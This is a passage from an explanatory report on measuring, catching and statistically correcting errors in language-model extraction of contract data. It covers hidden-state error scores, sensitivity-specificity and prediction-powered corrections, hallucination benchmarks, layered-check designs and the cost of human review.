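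If 2% of the company's 2.5 million cells are wrong, and the threshold flags 90% of those and 5% of the correct ones, people have to review 45,000 wrong cells and 122,500 correct ones. This takes about 2,800 hours at a minute each. If they fix every wrong cell they review, 5,000 remain, or 0.2%, which meets the company's target. But if they accept 23% of the wrong values, as Beck and colleagues' participants did with wrong years and categories, about 15,000 remain, or 0.6%, and the company misses its target.

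Calibration requires more checking as errors become rarer. At an error rate of 2%, the company has to check about 5,000 random cells to find 99 errors, and at 0.5% it has to check about 20,000. Planting errors reduces the checking needed, but planted errors may have different scores from real ones.

### Scores from inside the model

*Relational Deep Dive* (Chao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents ReDD, a system that derives its scores from the extraction model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer computes as the model writes a token. Earlier research found that hidden states contain information about whether an answer is correct, even when the answer itself doesn't show it.

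ReDD's method for finding errors, SCAPE, works as follows:

1. An open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, extracts the data, and the software saves the hidden states for each value.
2. People, or a committee of stronger models, label 50 extracted entries as right or wrong.
3. The software trains a small classifier for each layer it uses. Each classifier estimates the probability that a value is wrong, so every value gets a list of probabilities.
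4. The software uses another 150 labelled entries for calibration. It divides the possible lists of probabilities into regions and ranks the regions by how well they separate true labels from false ones.
5. It selects regions, starting with the best, until they cover the true labels of a chosen share of the calibration entries, 1 − α. A smaller α makes the method more cautious.
6. For each new value, it tests the labels "correct" and "wrong" against the selected regions. It accepts the value only if "correct" fits and "wrong" does not. Otherwise it flags the value for review.

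A second version, SCAPE-Hyb, also factors in how much the layers disagree. The table shows its results at the default α of 0.15. The first two result columns include missing values as well as wrong ones.

| Documents | Cells wrong before review | Cells wrong after review | Correct cells flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spider (text generated from database tables) | 6.2% | 1.0% | 4.5% |
| Bird (text generated from database tables) | 8.3% | 1.2% | 4.8% |
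| Galois | 7.4% | 1.2% | 5.2% |
| US medical-device filings | 9.2% | 1.7% | 4.9% |
| Legal contracts | 18.7% | 2.1% | 7.2% |

Chao and colleagues summarise their results as a fall in errors from up to 30% to below 1%. The 30% is the share of rows with an error, which is naturally higher than the share of wrong cells because a single wrong cell makes its row wrong. The default setting still leaves 1.0% to 2.1% of cells wrong, so it does not appear to support the claim of "below 1%" for either cells or rows.

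Stricter settings (lower α) can raise accuracy, but they require more human review. On Spider, people reviewed 4.9% of the output at α = 0.5, and 94.7% of cells were correct afterwards. At α = 0.3, they reviewed 9.2% and accuracy was 97.5%. At α = 0.01, they reviewed 31% and accuracy was 99.8%. Chao and colleagues do not report any mistakes by reviewers, so these figures seem to assume that people correct every error they see.

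At the rates in the contract results, selective review would take longer than checking every contract. Reviewers would have to look at about 560,000 of the company's 2.5 million cells, or between five and six per contract. At a minute per cell, this would take over 9,000 hours, compared with 5,000 hours for checking every contract at three minutes each. Reviewing a contract's flagged cells together would reduce the difference, but the company would probably do better to improve the extraction first.

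### What the guarantee covers

SCAPE guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − α, the labels that fit a new value will include the true one. The proof assumes that the calibration entries and the new ones are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. A calibration set drawn at random from the archive satisfies this assumption, but one drawn from last year's contracts may not, because a new supplier's template could cause errors that the set doesn't contain. Chao and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee may weaken in such cases.

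A more serious limitation is that the guarantee covers right and wrong values together. Suppose 94 of 100 values are right and a method accepts all 100. The label "correct" is then true for 94% of the values, which satisfies an 85% guarantee even though the method caught none of the six errors. Chao and colleagues' published calibration rule does not treat errors separately, although they describe the theorem as a guarantee for erroneous extractions.

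This is a gap in the guarantee, though SCAPE caught most errors in the experiments. Calibrating on wrong values alone, as in the example with 99 errors, would close the gap. But if 6% of entries are wrong, a random calibration set of 150 contains only about nine errors, too few to support a strong guarantee.

SCAPE also needs access to hidden states, so it works with open models but not with most commercial ones, whose interfaces return only text. The experiments used 200 labelled entries for each query, although labels from a committee of models gave nearly the same accuracy as human labels.

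### Why a model's own confidence is a weaker score

Chao and colleagues tested two scores similar to a much simpler method, in which the model marks each value as "high" or "low" confidence and people review the low ones. One score measured how often the model repeated an answer over several runs, and the other came from asking the model to rate its certainty. On the contracts, review raised the share of correct cells from 81.3% to 82.1% with the first score and 86.3% with the second. SCAPE-Hyb raised it to 97.9% and flagged slightly fewer correct cells.

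Part of the difference may come from the test itself, because SCAPE-Hyb learned from labelled examples of the model's errors, while the simpler scores used a fixed threshold. A confidence label is still likely to be weaker. The model generates the label in the same way as the value, so if it mistakes the second-year price for the first-year price, it will probably still report high confidence. A label with two or three levels is also too coarse for setting a threshold. If the model marks 98% of cells as "high", the company cannot rank the cells within that group.

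A confidence score can still help once people have compared it with real errors. *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?* (2024) collects human answers for some items and trains a predictor to estimate the model's error from its stated confidence. These estimates then help determine which items people should check next.

### Correcting a share

Wrong cells that nobody reviews still affect any statistic based on the table. Suppose the pipeline records an unlimited-liability clause in 2,000 of the 100,000 contracts, or 2%. To correct this share, the company needs to know the pipeline's sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of contracts with the clause in which the pipeline finds it. Specificity is the share of contracts without the clause for which the pipeline records none.

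The observed share consists of correct findings and false ones:

observed share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share).

Solving for the true share gives

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Epidemiologists call this correction the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on screening tests. With a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.99, the true share is (0.02 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.01/0.94, or about 1.1%, so only about 1,060 contracts have the clause. The pipeline finds roughly 1,010 of them and adds 990 false ones, so nearly half of its findings are wrong even though its specificity is 99%.

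For a rare clause, the corrected share depends heavily on the specificity. If the specificity is 0.985 instead of 0.99, the corrected share falls to 0.5%, and at 0.98 it is zero. At 0.975 it is negative, which is impossible and means that the estimates do not fit the data.

*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example from a survey in East Africa, in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV. The correction lowers this to 2.4%. Its standard error is 3.7 percentage points, so the true figure could be anywhere from zero to nearly 10%. Most of the uncertainty arises because the estimate of specificity came from only 32 people without HIV.

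The sensitivity and specificity also have to apply to the documents in question, so values from a published benchmark are a poor choice, just as its error rate is. The correction also fails if the pipeline finds nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a model judge that reported no failures in a batch of conversations. The judge was known to miss most failures, so its count of zero gave almost no information about the true number.

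### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects a total without estimating sensitivity or specificity. It combines the full set of extracted values with a small random sample that people have checked:

corrected average = average of all extracted values − average error in the sample,

where each error is the extracted value minus the true one.

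Suppose the average first-year price in the company's table is 52,000 euros. People check 500 random contracts and find that 485 prices are right, while the other 15 are too high by 50,000 euros on average. The average error in the sample is 15 × 50,000 / 500 = 1,500 euros. The corrected average is therefore 50,500 euros, and the estimate of total spending falls from 5.2 billion to 5.05 billion euros.

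The company could also ignore the model and use only the 500 checked prices, but the result would be far less precise. If prices have a standard deviation of 80,000 euros, the margin of error is 1.96 × 80,000 / √500, or about 7,000 euros. Prediction-powered inference only has to estimate the average error, and errors vary much less because most of them are zero. If their standard deviation is 10,000 euros, the margin is about 880 euros. (With only 15 errors in the sample, that margin is itself a rough estimate.)

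The correction is right on average even if the model is badly biased, because a random sample contains the same bias as the full table. A tuned version also allows for a model that is simply unreliable:

corrected average = average of checked values + λ × (average of all extracted values − average of extracted values in the sample).

Setting λ to 1 gives the first formula, while setting it to 0 uses only the checked sample. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that a suitable λ makes the estimate at least as precise as one from the checked sample alone.

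The gain is smaller for rare yes/no facts. The table applies variance formulas from *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) to the liability clause, assuming that people check 1,000 random contracts.

| Method | Estimate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Count the clause in the checked contracts only | 1.1 ± 0.64 |
| Correct with sensitivity and specificity from the sample | 1.1 ± 0.67 |
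| Prediction-powered inference | 1.1 ± 0.63 |
| Prediction-powered inference with the best λ | 1.1 ± 0.46 |

In this case, the sensitivity and specificity correction is slightly less precise than ignoring the model. Chen and colleagues prove that prediction-powered inference is more precise than that correction when samples are large. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out the older method's one advantage, which is that its calibration can in principle be reused on other data. The company could apply this year's sensitivity and specificity to next year's contracts if it had good reason to think the pipeline made errors at the same rates.

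### Why the individual records stay wrong

The corrected total does not show which prices are wrong, so Harrow's cell still contains 510,000 euros. The company knows that its prices are too high by 1,500 euros on average, but subtracting 1,500 from every price would introduce errors into the 97% that are correct.

Correcting the 15 wrong prices in the sample does not make the total correct either. It removes 750,000 euros of error, which lowers the average across the 100,000 contracts by only 7.50 euros. A correction for the whole archive may not be accurate for a single supplier or year. The company needs enough checked contracts from each supplier whose spending it wants to report.

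Reviewers' mistakes also carry over into the total. If they accept 23% of the wrong prices in the sample, and those errors are of typical size, they will find an average error of only about 1,155 euros, and the corrected total will be 34.5 million euros too high. It is therefore worth having people read the sample without seeing the model's answers, even if they see them when reviewing the rest of the archive.

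Selective review and statistical correction can use the same human checks if every cell has some chance of being checked. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) describes a related correction method that requires each item to have a known, nonzero probability of being sampled. The company could check all the flagged cells and a random 1% of the others, then count each error found in that sample 100 times. If people checked only the flagged cells, the company would have no estimate of the errors in the unflagged cells, which remain in its database.

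## Where the views part: better models, combined checks and cost

Every remedy takes time or money and still leaves some wrong cells in the table. People who accept this disagree about whether better models will soon make outside checks unnecessary, whether any design can guarantee a table without errors, and how much checking is worthwhile.

### Whether better models will make checks unnecessary

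Some people expect the problem to disappear as models improve. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* cites Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, as saying that language models no longer hallucinate. A more cautious view is that models are improving so quickly that elaborate checks a company builds today may be unnecessary with next year's model.

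There is good evidence that models are improving on long inputs. In one test, MRCR, the model must reproduce a particular one of eight very similar passages hidden in a long conversation. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of its newest flagship model, reports a score of 96.3% on conversations of 512,000 to a million tokens, compared with 73.8% for the previous flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol. Similar passages made earlier models copy from the wrong place, so this improvement should help with contracts that repeat the same phrases.

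Some models are also very good at recognising that a document lacks a value. In *HALC-Bench*, Dilmegani asked models 204 questions, each about a metric that was missing from a long document. Claude Fable 5 got all of them right, GPT-5.5 98.1% and Claude Opus 4.8 81.4%. Fable ran in an "agentic" setup, so the comparison may not be equal. A perfect score on 204 questions is also compatible with a true error rate of about 1.5%. GPT-5.5 did better than Opus here but fabricated values far more often in PhantomFill's required fields, so the ranking depends on the task.

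Other tests with a supplied source show much higher error rates than the company's 0.5%. Anthropic measures "input hallucinations", which *Honesty & Hallucinations* defines as cases where Claude claims to have tools it lacks or invents content from missing inputs. According to *Anthropic Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, fewer hallucinations* (2026), Opus 4.7 responded honestly to 91.8% of prompts that referred to missing material, and Claude Mythos Preview to 93.8%. When the prompt requested an unavailable tool, the rates were 89.5% for Opus and 84.8% for Mythos. These tests only use prompts where something is missing, but most contract fields have a value, so the error rate across a whole table would probably be lower.

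Models can also give the right answer and cite the wrong evidence. The Decoder's *AI models often give the right answers* describes CiteVQA, a set of 1,897 questions about PDFs that average 41 pages. The model has to answer each question and mark the exact paragraph, table or figure that supports the answer. GPT-5.4 scored 87.1 out of 100 for its answers, but 59 when the citation also had to be correct. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the highest combined score, 76. In data extraction, a wrong citation can cause a correct price to be rejected or send a reviewer to the wrong clause.

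Even the leading models of 2025 were weak at staying faithful to supplied documents. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports faithfulness scores of 69.6% for GPT-5, 69.0% for Gemini 3 Pro and 62.1% for Claude Opus 4.5. These scores are for written answers, which contain more claims than a single table cell.

On HalluHard, a test of conversations on law, research, medicine and programming, the hallucination rate fell from 71.8% for GPT-5 to 53.8% for the newer GPT-5.2 Thinking, according to The Decoder. Web search also helped. On research questions, it cut Claude Opus 4.5's rate of invented references from 38.6% to 7%, but the rate of claims that the cited source did not support fell from 83.9% only to 29.5%. The models had to find their own sources, so these rates do not apply to extraction. But if the same pattern holds there, fabrications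 will become rare sooner than misreadings.

Several of the most prominent figures measure something other than extraction errors. OpenAI's announcement says the rate on an "internal hallucination benchmark" fell from 12.2% for Sol to 4.2% for Astra. This benchmark appears to measure false claims about the model's own capabilities, because OpenAI also writes that Astra is three times less likely to make such claims. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that OpenAI changed Sol's figure to 9.4% after publication and later restored it.

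OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a different test, based on conversations in which users had reported factual errors. Astra made substantially fewer errors than Sol, but OpenAI warns that these error rates do not represent normal use. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) reports that Google's model is the least likely to hallucinate, but the test behind this claim measures how well models recall facts, not how well they read a document.

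The closest thing to a long-running record is the *Hallucination Leaderboard* from Vectara, a search software company. It scores models' summaries of supplied articles. In April 2025, the best model's measured hallucination rate was 0.7%. Newer rates are not comparable with that one because Vectara has since introduced a harder benchmark. The old scores also came from an automatic detector, whose own mistakes matter when the rate is below 1%. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), Vectara's researchers say they developed a new detector because of the limits of such detectors.

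These tests show that models are improving, but none tracks the error rate on extracted cells across model generations. To settle the dispute, researchers would have to run each new flagship model on the same contracts with the same schema and no outside checks. Two people would independently prepare the reference answers, and the researchers would count fabrications, misreadings and omissions separately. If all three rates in a sample of several thousand cells fell below what the company can accept, it could drop most of its checks for that kind of document.

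### A lower rate can still mean more errors

Suppose a new model cuts the company's error rate from 0.5% to 0.05%. Extraction is now so reliable and cheap that the company also runs it on invoices, emails and delivery notes, and the database grows from 2.5 million cells to 50 million. The number of wrong cells doubles, from 12,500 to 25,000.

Those errors are also harder to notice. Someone reading contracts at three minutes each would come across a wrong cell about every 24 minutes at the old rate, and every four hours at the new one. None of the experiments with human reviewers tested such a low rate, but people who almost never see an error will probably miss a larger share of them.

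Audits also become longer. To claim an error rate below 0.05%, the company needs to check 6,000 cells instead of 600 and find no errors. At a minute per cell, that takes about 100 hours. At that error rate, an auditor who is wrong about one cell in 200 would report ten times as many correct cells as errors as they would real errors.

Samani and Atkeson (2026), in *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility*, a review of how engineers can manage unreliable models, advise against stopping checks even when they rarely find errors. Without checks, engineers cannot detect that a model has become less reliable, for example after an update. Samani and Atkeson recommend continuing to check a random sample and estimating the error rate again after each change to the model or its inputs. Even if better models make it unnecessary to check every cell, the company will still need audits to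 confirm this.

### Claims of zero error

Răduță, Velicu and colleagues (2026), in *Zero Hallucination, by Construction*, agree that better models will not solve the problem. They work for FlowX.AI, a software company, and argue that a system can enforce "zero hallucination" even though its model makes mistakes. Their design, HALO, has six layers:

1. The model answers from approved documents rather than from memory.
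2. Ordinary code controls the order of the steps and limits what the model can do.
3. A model judge and deterministic checks compare each output with its source.
4. The system abstains or asks a person when the evidence is weak.
5. A log records every step.
6. Continuous monitoring looks for falling quality and tests possible repairs.

The argument for several layers of checks is that the share of errors escaping all of them is the product of the shares each one misses. If three independent checks each miss 5% of errors, together they miss 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.0125%, which would leave one or two of 12,500 errors.

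That is impressively low but not zero, and it holds only if the checks do not miss the same errors, as two models often do. If none of the checks can detect a tenth of the 12,500 errors, at least 1,250 will remain however many layers the company adds. Răduță and colleagues acknowledge among their limitations that "a residual escape rate remains", which contradicts the usual meaning of their title.

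An error can escape their scoring method, which gives an extracted amount 0.30 points if it occurs in the document, 0.40 if it stands next to the expected label, 0.15 for a valid format and 0.15 for a plausible size. In their example, the correct total of €1,234.56 scores 1.00. If the model swaps two digits and returns €1,243.56, the score falls to 0.30 and the system flags the value.

The Harrow contract is harder. It reads, "The price is EUR 480,000 in the first contract year and EUR 510,000 from the second contract year." If the code looks for an amount immediately after the label "first contract year", it finds 510,000. The wrong price then scores 1.00 and the right one 0.60. A developer could reverse the rule for this sentence, but it would then fail on a contract that reads "First contract year: EUR 480,000".

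Omissions are a bigger gap. Răduță and colleagues list nine kinds of failure and the layer that should contain each, but the list doesn't include cases where the model leaves out a value that the document states. So even if HALO prevented every hallucination, a table could still contain wrong cells.

They tested only two parts of the design, the deterministic matching and the model judge, on 2,700 answers, summaries and descriptions that older models had written from supplied sources. The matching code caught 84% of the responses that contained a hallucination, but their figures imply that it flagged about 71% of all responses, including nearly two-thirds of those without a hallucination. When the system withheld the half of the responses with the weakest support, 24% of the rest still contained a hallucination.

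The model judge separated good responses from bad ones much better than the code did, with an AUROC of about 0.84 compared with 0.64, where 0.5 is chance. Averaging the two scores was slightly worse than using the judge alone, so adding a check does not help if the system combines the results badly. The code would probably do better on extracted cells, because a price or a date is easier to match than free text, but the experiment does not support a claim of zero errors.

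### What a validator can enforce

Samani and Atkeson make a narrower argument that holds up better. If an independent validator tests every output against a requirement and never approves a violation, no violation gets through, however unreliable the model is.

Their example comes from a 2023 experiment in which GPT-4 planned how to rearrange a set of blocks. A program checked each plan against the rules and the goal, and sent invalid plans back with an explanation. The number of valid plans rose from 40 out of 100 to 88 after revisions. A robot that carries out only the plans the program accepts would leave the other 12 problems unsolved, but it would never carry out an invalid plan, even though the model produced many.

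This works because a short list of rules fully defines a valid plan. For a contract's first-year price, code can enforce some requirements but not the most important one.

| Requirement | Can code enforce it? | Error that can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| The price is a positive number | Yes | Any wrong positive number |
| The price occurs in the contract | Yes | A price for another year |
| The price equals the sum of the quarterly payments | Yes, if the contract lists them | A price and payments that all come from the second year |
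| The price is the one that applies in the first year | Not in general | |

To enforce the last requirement in every contract, a developer would need code that interprets any pricing clause correctly. With such code, the company could extract the prices without the language model.

A guarantee about the filled cells also does not cover the empty ones. A pipeline that returned null for every field would have no fabrications or misreadings, but its table would be useless. A rejected value, like the 12 unsolved block problems, leaves work for somebody else.

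Where no validator exists, a system can limit the risk instead. Samani and Atkeson describe KnowNo, a robot planner in which the model scores several possible actions against a threshold set, as in selective review, using examples with known answers. If only one action scores above the threshold, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks the user. A contract pipeline could do the same with prices. If both 480,000 and 510,000 scored above the threshold, a person would choose between them. This limits the error rate to a level above zero.

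A single silent error in the finished table would disprove a claim of zero errors, but no audit can prove the claim, because even a clean sample leaves room for a small error rate. A more useful test would be to run all six of HALO's layers on real contracts, including some with two prices or missing pages, and publish the share of cells that were still wrong. The company can check a claim about a specific requirement, such as "every amount in the table occurs in its contract", by inspecting the validator's code and rerunning it on the whole table.

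### Which remedy suits which error

People disagree about how much to check partly because they have different errors in mind. They have good reason to trust a quotation check if they are worried about invented penalties, but not if they are worried about wrong years.

| Error | Instructions, schema and training | Checks with code | Second model or repeated run | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
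| Fabrication | Very effective when a required field forces the model to invent a value | Very effective if each value needs a quotation | Useful, but both models may accept a typical value | Effective if the reviewer looks for the supporting passage |
| Misreading | Clearer definitions and training can help | Weak, except where sums or related fields expose the error | Useful, but small deviations and shared errors get through | Useful, but reviewers accept many plausible values |
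| Omission | Strict instructions can make it worse | Weak, except for searches for related words | Useful if the second model reads the whole document | Slow, because the reviewer has to search the whole document |
| Error caused by a lost page or outdated file | No effect | Possible with page counts or an outside database | No effect if both models read the same file | Possible if the reviewer opens the original or current file |

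Statistical correction can adjust a total for all four kinds of error, provided that the people who check the sample use the right documents.

The evidence is strongest for fabrications, where several experiments tested the remedies directly. Many studies checked only the values the model returned, so the evidence is weakest for omissions.

### What combined checks leave behind

Suppose the company's 12,500 wrong cells consist of 5,000 fabrications, 5,000 misreadings and 2,500 omissions. The company adds a quotation check, a second model and a search for related words, and people review every cell that any of the three flags. The catch rates below are invented, but they follow the pattern in the table above.

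| Error | Wrong cells | Share caught | Caught | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | 5,000 | 95% | 4,750 | 250 |
| Misreading | 5,000 | 50% | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Omission | 2,500 | 40% | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Total | 12,500 | 66% | 8,250 | 4,250 |

If the reviewers correct every error they see, the error rate falls from 0.5% to 0.17%. Fabrications fall from 40% of the errors before the checks to 6% afterwards. A further check for fabrications could remove at most 250 errors, so the company should work on misreadings and omissions next.

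The checks also flag correct cells. With a false-rejection rate of 1%, they flag about 24,900 of the 2,487,500 correct cells, or three for every error they catch. Reviewers therefore have to look at about 33,100 flagged cells, which takes 550 hours at a minute each. The Italian tax-court filter removed 3% of genuine citations. At that rate, the checks would flag nine correct cells for every error they catch.

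The result also depends on the reviewers. If they accept 23% of the wrong values they see, about 6,150 errors remain instead of 4,250, and the error rate is 0.25%.

Deleting the flagged values automatically would save the 550 hours but could more than double the number of wrong cells, to over 32,000. The flagged fabrications would correctly become empty cells, but the 2,500 flagged misreadings would become omissions, the flagged omissions would stay empty, and up to 24,900 correct values would be lost.

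### When a check is worth its cost

People in regulated industries tend to favour more checks. Răduță and colleagues argue that a declined answer almost always costs a bank or an insurer less than a confident wrong one. Others argue that false alarms use up the time automation was supposed to save, and that many errors do little harm.

Samani and Atkeson treat this as a question of expected cost. In the block-planning experiment, GPT-4 also judged 100 plans. It accepted 38 of the 45 invalid plans and rejected one of the 55 valid ones. Using this judge would mean paying for 100 checks and losing one good plan to stop seven bad ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much damage a bad plan does. GPT-4 dates from 2023 and newer judges are better, but the same comparison applies to them.

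For the company, reviewing the flagged cells pays off if

errors caught × cost of a wrong cell > cells flagged × cost of a review.

Reviewing the flagged cells is worthwhile only if a wrong cell costs at least four times as much as a review, because reviewers have to check 33,125 cells to catch 8,250 errors. The company could leave the table as it is, review the flagged cells for about €33,000, or have people check all 100,000 contracts for €300,000. These figures assume that a minute of a reviewer's time costs one euro, and they exclude the cost of running the software. The next table adds the cost of the remaining errors, assuming that reviewers correct every error in the cells they check.

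| Cost of one wrong cell | No further checks | Review flagged cells | Review every contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| €1 | €12,500 | €37,375 | €300,000 |
| €20 | €250,000 | €118,125 | €300,000 |
| €100 | €1,250,000 | €458,125 | €300,000 |

The cheapest choice is to do nothing if a wrong cell costs €1, to review the flagged cells if it costs €20, and to review every contract if it costs €100. Full review becomes the cheapest option at about €63 per wrong cell. That threshold rises to about €82 if reviewers miss 23% of the errors in the cells they check under either method.

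Errors cost more in some fields than in others, so one policy for the whole table is rarely best. A wrong first-year price could distort a budget by €30,000, as it does for Harrow, while a wrong notice period in an expired contract may cost nothing. The company could review all the flagged prices and penalties, and audit the less important fields occasionally.

The company should also measure each check separately. Suppose the search for related words catches the 1,000 omissions but causes half of all the false alarms. Each omission it catches then costs about €13 in reviews, while each error the other checks catch costs less than €3. This difference is not visible in the combined average of €4. If an undetected omission in a field costs €5, the company should switch off the search for that field and keep the other checks.

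If a better model makes only 1,250 errors and the checks keep the same catch and false-rejection rates, the checks catch 825 errors but still flag nearly 25,000 correct cells. The reviews are then justified only if a wrong cell costs at least about €31, rather than €4. This supports the view that better models will make many checks uneconomical, although a check with very few false alarms could still be worth keeping.

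A trial on a few hundred contracts could settle much of this for one company. People would check the contracts without seeing the flags, then count the errors that each check caught and the correct values it flagged. If the trial contained too few real errors, the company could plant some. The cost of a wrong cell is harder to estimate, because the damage often happens in another department months later. The company could start by tracing disputed invoices, missed cancellation dates and corrected budgets back to the cells that caused them.
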